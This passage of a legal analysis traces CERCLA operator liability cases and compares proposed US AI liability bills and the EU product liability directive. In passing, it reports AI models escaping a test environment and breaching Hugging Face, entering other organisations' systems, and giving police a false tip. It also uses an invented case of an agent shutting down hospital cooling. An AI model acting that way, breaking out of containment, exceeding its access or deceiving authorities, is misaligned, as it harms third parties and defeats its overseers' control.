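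The D.C. Circuit held that the government was not an operator under either test. Financing the mine and buying its output were not management. The government's right to inspect gave it no power to run anything, and its power of seizure depended on events that never happened. The judges could not see how even a test of authority could cover "a contingent authority that was never triggered". This is a useful limit on *Nurad*, since a landlord who may enter and empty a tank today has more authority than one who may do so only after a tenant breaks the lease and refuses to fix the breach.

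The D.C. Circuit relied on *Edward Hines Lumber v. Vulcan Materials*, a 1988 Seventh Circuit case about a supplier that sold a wood-treatment business its main chemical. The supplier could inspect the production process because the finished product carried the supplier's trademark, but it had no right to choose or direct the workers. The Seventh Circuit held that it was not an operator. The D.C. Circuit did leave room for liability based on one kind of indirect control, saying that the Mafia might properly be liable for what a legally independent firm did if it had such a hold over the firm that the firm was merely its pawn.

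The D.C. Circuit decided *East Bay* five weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods*. The justices did not need to decide whether a company with authority over waste is an operator if it never exercises that authority, because the dispute was about what CPC's people had done. But "manage", "direct" and "conduct" all describe action, so *Bestfoods* is more consistent with the majority of circuits than with *Nurad*. *Bestfoods* also changed the older actual-control test. Some courts had used it to ask whether a parent controlled its subsidiary, and they now have to ask about the parent's control of the facility instead.

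### Two wartime factories

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has twice considered how much pressure a powerful customer can put on a factory without becoming its operator. In both cases the customer was the government during wartime.

The Third Circuit's *FMC Corp. v. United States Dept. of Commerce* (1994) concerned a rayon plant at Front Royal, Virginia. Early in World War II, Japan's advance through Asia cut off 90% of the American supply of crude rubber. The government needed a stronger rayon for tyres and other products, so the War Production Board commissioned the plant's owner, American Viscose, to convert the plant to make it. FMC bought the site in 1963. Inspections in 1982 found carbon bisulfide, a chemical used to make the rayon, in the groundwater, and FMC later sued the government for a share of the cleanup costs.

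The court concluded that the government was an operator because it had exercised substantial control over the plant and the waste would not have existed without its activities. The government decided what the plant would make, controlled the price and supply of its raw materials, and supplied some of its equipment. It helped supervise the workers and could remove incompetent ones. It also set the product's price and decided who could buy it. Government staff at the plant saw the waste being dumped, and government-owned machines produced and disposed of some of it.

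Several judges disagreed. Chief Judge Sloviter argued in her dissent in *FMC Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* that Congress had never given up the government's immunity from lawsuits over this kind of wartime work. The D.C. Circuit later rejected that argument in *East Bay* because CERCLA treats the government like any private party, whether it exerts control by contract or by regulation. Other critics feared that companies would use *FMC* to pass enormous clean-up costs back to the government, according to *WWII Era Government Contractor Indemnification Clauses Come to the Fore in CERCLA* (2016), a note in a Harvard law journal.

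*PPG* showed how much *Bestfoods* had narrowed that route. From about 1915, the Natural Products Refining Corporation made chromium chemicals in Jersey City and piled most of its waste sludge outdoors, uncovered. PPG bought the site in 1954 and did the same until 1963. PPG estimates it has spent $367 million since 1990 cleaning up the contamination. In 2012 it sued the government over what had happened there during the two world wars.

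The best evidence came from the Second World War, when the government controlled raw-material prices, how much ore the company could buy and which customers it could sell to. The plant moved from a six-day week to a seven-day week after an Army representative suggested it. In 1944 officials recommended a quicker process, which left more chromium in the sludge. The company had said it would need a subsidy for the wasted ore, and a government agency considered buying the sludge but refused. The company switched to the quicker process anyway.

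The Third Circuit rejected PPG's argument that, because the government knew the process produced hazardous waste, pressing for more output amounted to ordering more waste. The court reasoned that knowing about a practice is not the same as carrying it out, and that the government's power to seize the plant did not matter because it had neither used that power nor threatened to. Officials had recommended the quicker process but had not demanded it, and the company could have bought richer Russian ore instead, as other manufacturers did. Most importantly, the company itself chose to leave the sludge outdoors, a practice that began before the wars and continued after them. The judges accepted that there might have been less waste without the wartime demand, but they gave more weight to who had decided how to raise output and what to do with the waste.

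The Third Circuit also insisted that *FMC* was still correct, and listed four differences between the cases. At Front Royal the government had built and kept ownership of new facilities near the plant, had a representative on site, ordered a different product, and supplied employees to install equipment. Not all of these concern waste, and ordering a different product looks like the kind of general direction that *PPG* held to be insufficient. The more convincing difference is that government machines produced and disposed of some of the waste at Front Royal, while nobody from the government had any part in the sludge heaps in Jersey City. The court's attitude may also have changed between the two decisions. Judge Roth, who had joined the dissent in *FMC*, was one of the three judges who decided *PPG*.

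### The lender that might have intervened

The most important dispute over unused power concerned lenders. A lender that takes a factory as security often holds some form of title to it, so it could count as the owner. CERCLA originally protected lenders in a single sentence, which excluded anyone who held signs of ownership mainly to protect a security interest, "without participating in the management" of the facility. The statute did not define "participating."

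In 1976 Fleet Factors began lending to Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth-printing company in Georgia, against the money its customers owed it. Fleet also took the plant and its contents as security. Swainsboro filed for bankruptcy protection in 1979 and stopped printing in February 1981. Fleet then oversaw the sale of the leftover cloth. In 1982 it hired a liquidator, Baldwin, to auction the equipment, and let another firm, Nix, remove what remained. In January 1984 the EPA found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the plant. The clean-up cost nearly $400,000.

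In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit held that a lender was liable if its part in the borrower's financial management was large enough to indicate "a capacity to influence" how the borrower treated hazardous waste. The lender did not need to have made any decision about waste, as long as it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose". It could still monitor the business and take occasional financial decisions to protect its loan. This standard fell between those proposed by the two parties. The government argued that a lender should lose its protection if it participated in management at all, while Fleet argued that only day-to-day involvement in operations should count, not participation in financial decisions.

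Lenders objected that a bank that pressed a borrower to deal with leaking drums would be creating evidence of its own influence, so it was safer to ignore them. The Eleventh Circuit had foreseen this concern and called it unfounded. It expected lenders to inspect a borrower's waste systems before lending, charge more where the systems were poor, and insist on improvements afterwards. It also reasoned that a lender already so involved that it expected to lose its protection would have a strong reason to fix the problem. That is sound for lenders in that position, but those that were still protected had every reason to avoid getting more involved. They also could not easily tell how much involvement would end their protection, since a court would infer their capacity to influence the borrower from the general extent of their involvement.

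The decision "stirred the financial community", the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia wrote in *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), and the EPA responded in 1992 with a rule on what lenders could do. Under the rule, a lender lost its protection only if it actually participated in management, either by taking charge of environmental compliance or by running substantially all of the borrower's operations as a manager would.

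The Georgia court applied this rule when the case went to trial. Before Baldwin arrived, Fleet had funded the payroll for the few remaining workers, paid some bills directly, and approved every shipment of cloth and its price and credit terms. The judge held that all of this was protected, because a reasonable lender trying to recover its money would probably have done the same, and no Fleet employee had worked at the plant. The government had also claimed that Fleet blocked the sale of some chemicals, which the Eleventh Circuit had treated as evidence of control over the waste. The trial showed only that one or two requests for permission to sell them had not properly reached Fleet.

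Fleet still lost. Baldwin had handled hazardous substances while preparing for the auction, and the judge held that the protection did not cover this or Nix's salvage work. Fleet was liable because both firms were its agents. The capacity-to-influence test had alarmed lenders across the country, but Fleet's liability was based on what its agents had physically done at the plant.

In 1994 the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's rule in *Kelley v. EPA* because Congress had not authorised the agency to decide by regulation who was liable. Congress then put much the same test into the statute in 1996. Under the U.S. Code, participation now means "actually participating in the management or operational affairs" of the facility. A capacity to influence operations, or an unexercised right to control them, is not enough.

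While the borrower still has possession, a lender loses its protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance to the point of becoming responsible for how the site handles hazardous substances. It also loses it by acting as a manager, either of day-to-day environmental compliance or of nearly all the site's other operations. Financial and administrative functions do not count as operations for this purpose. As long as it stays short of that, a lender may:

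- hold its security, release it or abandon it;
- write environmental conditions and warranties into the loan;
- monitor the borrower and enforce the loan's terms;
- inspect the site as often as it likes;
- require the borrower to clean up a release;
- give financial or other advice to prevent a default or a fall in the property's value;
- renegotiate the loan, or hold off from enforcing it;
- use its other legal remedies if the borrower breaks the agreement;
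- carry out certain clean-up work itself, for example under the direction of a government coordinator.

A lender that stayed out of management may also foreclose, keep the business running or wind it up, and prepare the property for sale. It must try to sell at the earliest commercially reasonable time.

The list resolves the lenders' objection because they can now inspect a site and demand a clean-up without risking liability, though it does not require them to do either. Congress wrote these provisions for lenders, but Schiffer suggested to the Supreme Court in *Bestfoods* that they were a helpful guide to when any corporation participates in management.

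### Three questions about control

These cases depend on three questions, which can also be asked about a company connected with other kinds of harm. The questions apply only to liability as an operator, so a landlord could answer no to all three and still be liable for the full amount as an owner.

1. **Did the company have authority over the activity?** Leases and contracts are the best evidence, and past conduct can help to show what they meant in practice. The Baltimore tenants had no authority over the tanks. A power that arises only after some other event is weak evidence of authority until that event occurs.
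2. **Did it use that authority?** Under *Nurad* it did not have to. Most other courts have required action, and Congress requires it for lenders. Inspecting a site or giving advice that the recipient is free to ignore will not usually be enough.
3. **Did it use it over the operation that caused the harm?** A company can set prices, budgets and output without operating a plant in CERCLA's sense. It becomes an operator when it takes charge of the waste, or of decisions about complying with the rules on pollution.

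## Whom would the proposed US laws hold liable?

In CERCLA, Congress listed the parties who are liable. It has enacted no such list for AI, so someone harmed by an AI system has to sue under general law, mostly state negligence and product liability law. Members of Congress and campaign groups have proposed many alternatives since 2025. Nearly all would hold the developer liable, but they differ on the deployer's liability, and few mention the compute owner.

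### What an injured person can claim today

To win a negligence claim against a developer, an injured person must show what a careful developer would have done differently, and courts have rarely had to decide that. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or how careful companies must be when building agents. The developer and the business using the agent both shape its behaviour, so each can blame the other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

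Courts developed product liability for physical goods and have disagreed about whether software is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court let a product liability claim against the developer proceed, holding that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design, not the content it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable. It also involved a company that offered its own chatbot to the public, so it offers limited guidance on a model that another firm has built into a scheduling agent.

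If an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and breached the AI software company Hugging Face, with no direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the CFAA could reach a company whose models do this. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the act requires proof of intent, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the break-in.

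Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. This gap exists where the company took reasonable care. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, however carefully it chose and supervised them, but no settled rule treats an AI agent as an employee. If the company was careless, the injured person still has a negligence claim, with the problems of proof just described.

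### Should the developer pay without fault?

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk argued that courts or legislatures should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Negligence cases focus on particular precautions, and for some of the worst risks, nobody yet knows an effective one.

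Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1.2 billion loss. The only known way to remove the risk is to withhold the feature that lets the agent log in to other systems, which would cost the developer $50 million in sales. The expected loss is $1.2 million, so under Hand's formula releasing the agent is not careless, and the victims bear any loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears the loss. The developer would probably still release the agent, because $1.2 million is much less than $50 million, but it could gain up to $1.2 million by finding a cheaper fix and would have to include the risk in its price.

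Defenders of negligence reply that a developer cannot prevent everything its customers do, and that making it pay regardless of fault could discourage useful products and make deployers careless. They also think courts can improve negligence law without abandoning it. The injured person's main difficulty is that the developer holds the evidence. A legislature can address this by requiring developers to keep test records and letting courts assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends more research on combining approaches to liability for AI agents.

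The argument for strict liability is strongest for very large losses from risks the developer cannot explain, and weakest for ordinary mistakes that a deployer could have caught. Neither strict liability nor negligence determines which companies should be defendants. A legislature could make the developer strictly liable and hold everyone else liable only for negligence, which is roughly what one of the proposals below would do.

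### The White House and existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better, according to Eastland, and President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and warned of unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just revealed that its models gave the police a false tip in a test, Stanciuc reports.

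Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes the document, which makes every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely". A hospital harmed by AI could not sue a company for breaking a commitment that is only morally binding.

Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Read literally, this would make developers strictly liable, which existing law mostly doesn't do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a stronger argument for the administration's position when he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He suggested that state tort law and the federal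 ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases over AI. But he also urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### Two model bills and the cloud company

The most detailed proposals are two model bills for state legislatures, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Neither has legal force unless a state enacts it. Both would make the developer the main defendant and bar it from arguing that the model acted on its own, a defense California's AB 316 already bars. But the bills treat the companies around the developer in almost opposite ways.

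The first, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, applies only to very large losses. Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths;
- serious injury or illness in 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

A frontier AI developer is strictly liable for harm on this scale. To count as one, a company must have "conducted or directed" a training run above a set amount of computing, provisionally 10²⁶ operations, and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. If several such companies contributed to a model, for example because one built on another's model, they are jointly and severally liable. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is also liable for reasonably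 foreseeable catastrophes that the model or its descendants cause within five years.

Everyone else is exempt from liability under the act, including deployers, firms that build the model into other products, resellers, users, suppliers of data and tools, and universities. Companies that supply computing, cloud hosting or storage are also exempt, as long as they do not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, fine-tuning, evaluation or release. The exemption covers only this act, so an injured person could still sue any of these parties for negligence.

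This condition is a weaker test of practical control than it appears, because a cloud company that loses the exemption may still not be liable. Suppose a cloud company's engineers redesign a developer's training run so that it works across 100,000 chips. They may well have materially shaped the training, in which case the company loses the exemption. But the act makes only frontier AI developers liable, and helping with one training run does not obviously mean that the company develops, maintains or controls the model. A court might still hold the company liable by reading "conducted" and "maintains" broadly, but a legislature that wanted that result would do better to state it in the act.

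The test for affiliates does create liability. A company counts as a frontier AI developer if it controls one, or is under common control with one, through "day-to-day managerial authority" over building, testing or releasing AI models. This resembles *Bestfoods*, because liability depends on running the dangerous activity and not merely on owning the company that runs it. A cloud company that owns a third of a developer and has a seat on its board would not count as a developer under this test, but it probably would if it also put its own executive in charge of deciding which models are ready for release.

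The wording does not settle whether unused authority counts, the question that divided the courts over *Nurad*. The first sentence requires only "authority". The second excludes passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members who do not "exercise" it. The first sentence therefore covers a parent company that could manage the training every day but never does, and the second excludes that company only if a court accepts that it is a passive investor.

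The other model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no minimum loss and covers many more companies. It declares a frontier model to be a product and its developer the manufacturer, unless someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. The injured person must show that the model was defective. To decide whether it was, a court considers the developer's testing and security, and whether a person had a practical way to stop the model in time. A stop button that nobody could realistically press in time does not by itself protect the developer from liability. The developer must keep its records for six years, and if it fails to produce them, the court may draw conclusions against it.

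Deployers and distributors could be sued, as well as the developer. A deployer is anyone who "uses, operates, integrates, or makes available" the model, even for their own purposes, so the term includes many users. A distributor is another business that makes the model or its output available to third parties, "including by hosting", and there is no exemption for infrastructure providers.

It is unclear whether hosting covers a company that only rents out chips. A cloud company is plainly a distributor if it sells access to the model through its own online marketplace. If it rents machines to a developer that sells access itself, it can argue that only the developer makes the model available. The product bill's definition of a developer creates a second risk for cloud companies, because a company need meet only one of its two parts, while the catastrophic-harm bill requires both. A cloud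 company that keeps a customer's model running and updated might therefore "maintain" it, which would make the company a manufacturer.

A chip owner would still have a good defence under the product bill. A defendant would be liable only if its acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm, and supplying chips that worked properly will seldom meet that test. But the owner would have to win that argument in court, possibly after years of litigation, whereas the catastrophic-harm bill would let it leave the case early.

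The liability clause in the product bill is also ambiguous. It makes these companies jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that each one's conduct was a proximate cause. This probably means that any company whose conduct was a proximate cause can be sued for the whole loss, because the bill lets that company recover the others' shares from them. It could also mean that each company pays only its own share, but that would defeat the purpose of joint and several liability. Both bills also restrict contracts that pass the developer's liability to other companies.

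In the invented case, the $1.2 billion of hospital damage exceeds the first bill's property threshold, so the developer would have to pay even if its testing was excellent. That bill would exempt the cloud company, the software firm that built the agent, and the maintenance company. Under the product bill, the hospitals would first have to prove a defect, perhaps that nobody could halt the agent before the equipment failed. They could then sue the developer, the software firm and the maintenance company, and could try to include the cloud company. A state could pass both bills, since each leaves other claims intact, and the hospitals could then use both.

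### A federal product liability law

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. The main trial lawyers' association backs the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Like every bill in this Congress, it lapses if it has not passed by early January 2027.

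The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI LEAD Act* would make a developer liable if it was careless in designing the system or in providing instructions or warnings, if the system did not match an express promise, or if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The last ground is strict liability, so it would apply even if the developer took "all possible care". For a claim of careless design, the injured person would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects usually cause that kind of accident and nothing else was the sole cause. That would help people who cannot explain what went wrong inside a model.

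The act covers far more than frontier models, since its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that makes predictions or decisions. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system. Owning the chips on which someone else's model runs does not make a company a developer, because "owns" refers to the AI system. But a company that buys a failed developer's models, or commissions a model and keeps the rights to it, could be liable as a developer without having written any of the code.

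A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Using the system as the developer intended does not count as either. The court must, on request, dismiss a deployer that has done nothing wrong if the developer is solvent and before the court.

If the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can then seek to recover the money from the developer, but that right is usually worth little if the developer is bankrupt. The rule gives businesses a reason to check a developer's finances before they use its models. However, the definition of a deployer is extremely broad and includes anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use". Taken literally, this means a person who asks a chatbot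 for help at home could be held liable in place of its bankrupt developer. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that, and the word "may" lets a court avoid it.

A cloud company that only rents out machines is unlikely to be a deployer. A company that runs the model as a service for customers might be one, because a deployer can also be someone who "operates" a system for others. It could then be held liable if the developer went bankrupt, even if it had not altered the model.

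The act may not let the hospitals sue. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", but its enforcement section gives the right to sue to federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In a statute, "individual" usually means a human being, so a company that owned a ruined scanner might need to rely on an attorney general or on state law. The act would leave state law in place unless the two conflicted, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the act would apply to any lawsuit started after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. CERCLA also applied to harm that happened before it became law.

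### Proposals about agents

The break-ins of summer 2026 led to narrower proposals. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act for comment before formal introduction, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports.

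According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the proposal aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That would help the hospitals in the invented case, which had no contract with the developer or the software firm. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

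Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to address hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published on 1 October. The bill sets separate tests for operators and developers, both of whom would face criminal and civil liability, according to a Taiwanese press report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator, which here means whoever runs the agent and not an operator under CERCLA, would be liable if it knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it did not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

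As reported, the test is stricter for developers than for operators. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be liable for a danger it had overlooked, while an operator would be liable only if it actually knew of the danger. According to Roll Call, Hawley had said beforehand that the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one is aware of, and is harder to prove than negligence. The difference matters because the bill carries criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, but criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone.

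The bill might not help the hospitals either, because the scheduling agent in the invented case entered their systems with credentials the maintenance company had given it, rather than breaking in as the models did at Hugging Face. A prosecutor could still argue that permission to log in did not cover shutting down the cooling.

Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would help injured people identify whom to sue, but it would not make anyone liable. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for identifying AI agents on a network, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

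Rep. Gottheimer told Axios that companies should "know exactly who's behind" the agents on their networks. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from his office, quotes a supporter who welcomed the bill's use of existing internet infrastructure, such as the domain name system, to find agents. If this worked, a hospital could trace an agent to the business that sent it, which would be useful under any liability rule.

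### A statutory duty of care

Two Senate drafts would write a duty of care for AI companies into federal law. An injured person would then not have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty to strangers, but would normally still have to show that the company had breached its duty.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act on 18 March 2026. It would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks the bill would move AI regulation towards product liability (*Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would usually hold a deployer liable only if it had changed or misused the system. PYMNTS reports that Blackburn's draft would also end Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what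 their users post.

The other draft, from a group of Senate negotiators, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a model's release could prevent harm that the developer could never afford to pay for, which no liability rule can do by itself.

The negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. This could cancel any of the Future of Life Institute's bills that a state had enacted, if the override covered liability as well as regulation. Barnes & Thornburg says Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but expressly let states give more protection, and that its savings clause might leave general state consumer-protection law largely intact. A federal law meant to make AI safer could therefore weaken the claim of a person injured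 in a state with strict liability.

### Proposals that would protect developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer that publishes and maintains specified documentation about its model would be immune from civil claims over errors that arise from that use. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would override contrary state law but would still allow claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

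The argument for holding the doctor liable instead of the developer is that the doctor knows the patient, can check the AI's suggestion and usually has malpractice insurance, while the developer knows nothing about the case. This works well for mistakes that a competent doctor would notice. But doctors are generally liable only if they were careless. If a model makes a subtle error that no careful doctor would have caught, the patient has no claim against the doctor, and the RISE Act would remove the claim against the developer, so the patient would bear the loss.

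Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed a broader exchange in 2025. Private bodies that the government authorises and supervises would certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, leaving the customers liable. The advantage is that specialists would set standards before an accident, instead of a jury deciding afterwards what the developer should have done. The weakness is that certifiers would compete for developers' business and might do so by being lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on how well the government supervised them.

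*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a separate draft statute by Ball (2025), relies more on the courts. It would require transparency about frontier systems, "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI, and create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. California's governor recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with audits and outside safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

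### Parties and proposals

In the table, "user" means the deployer's customer, such as the maintenance company in the invented case.

| Proposal and status | Compute owner | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing state law, which the administration prefers | If careless and a cause of the harm | If careless; for defects where the court treats the AI as a product | If careless; sometimes as seller of a defective product | If careless |
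| Catastrophic-harm bill (model state bill, July 2026) | Exempt unless it shapes the model; even then, liable only if it counts as a developer | Strictly liable for catastrophic harm | Exempt | Exempt |
| Frontier product bill (model state bill, July 2026) | Possibly, if it hosts or maintains the model and is a proximate cause | Liable as manufacturer of a defective model | Jointly liable if a proximate cause | Counts as a deployer |
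| AI LEAD Act (introduced September 2025) | Not for owning chips; possibly if it operates the model for others and the developer cannot pay | Liable for carelessness, broken promises and defects | If it modifies or misuses the system, or the developer cannot answer | Counts as a deployer |
| CLAIM Act (discussion draft, October 2026) | Not a stated target | Liable even if careful | Not a stated target | Not a stated target |
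| AI Agent Accountability Act (introduced by October 2026) | Only if it counts as running the agent | Liable for hacking if safeguards were inadequate and it should have known of the ability | Liable if it runs the agent and knows of the danger | The same as the deployer |
| Trump America AI Act (discussion draft, March 2026) | Only if it is also a developer or deployer | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Only if it counts as a deployer |
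| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Depends on which AI firms owe the duty | Duty of care | Depends on which AI firms owe the duty | Not a stated target |
| RISE Act (introduced June 2025) | No special rule | Immune for errors in professional use, on conditions | Existing law | Professionals remain liable if careless |
| Ball's certification scheme (published 2025) | No special rule | If certified, protected from claims over customers' misuse | Answers for its own misuse | Answers for its own misuse |

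## Whom does European law hold liable?

The European Union has already rewritten its product liability law to cover AI, while Congress has not yet enacted any of the American proposals. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market, or first use commercially in the EU, after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but an AI system that is substantially changed by an update counts as a new product from then on.

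The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December. With a few exceptions, those laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive. Austria is almost certain to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by a new AI product will have to rely on existing national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

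### Software as a product

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it is installed on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. The directive treats a company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

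A company can be liable without having been careless, but only if its product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and what it may learn after release. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer gains little by arguing that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

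The developer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. The defence could matter a great deal for AI because researchers don't yet know how to detect some AI failures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) objects that rules like this bring fault back into a system that is supposed to work without it.

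### The liable businesses

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it made, or sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. In the invented case, the software firm is the manufacturer of the scheduling agent, and the developer's model is a component. An injured person could sue both the firm and the developer over a defective model. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the firm's design, such as a decision to let the agent shut down equipment without asking anyone.

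If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. A distributor is liable only if it is asked to identify a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier and fails to do so within a month. A business that merely uses a product is not on the list, so the maintenance company would face claims only under other national law.

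A business becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The business can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected. The EU's AI Act has its own rule on when a business takes over a provider's duties.

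### Control after the sale

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability for a defect that arose after it sold the product. But a software company, unlike a kettle maker, can change its product every week after selling it. The new directive removes this defence for defects in software, updates and connected services that are within the "manufacturer's control".

A manufacturer has control if it makes, authorises or consents to a modification or the addition of a component. It also has control if it can supply updates, even if it never does. This second rule resembles the *Nurad* test of unused authority, but it makes more sense for AI than for polluted sites, because the company that can repair a model is usually the one that built it.

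The directive does not expressly require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied an update needed to keep the product safe cannot avoid liability by saying that the product was safe when sold. The manufacturer is not responsible if the owner ignores an update. A developer that serves its model from the cloud can change it at any time, so under this definition the model stays within the developer's control for as long as the service runs.

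### Proving the case

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Someone with a plausible claim can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
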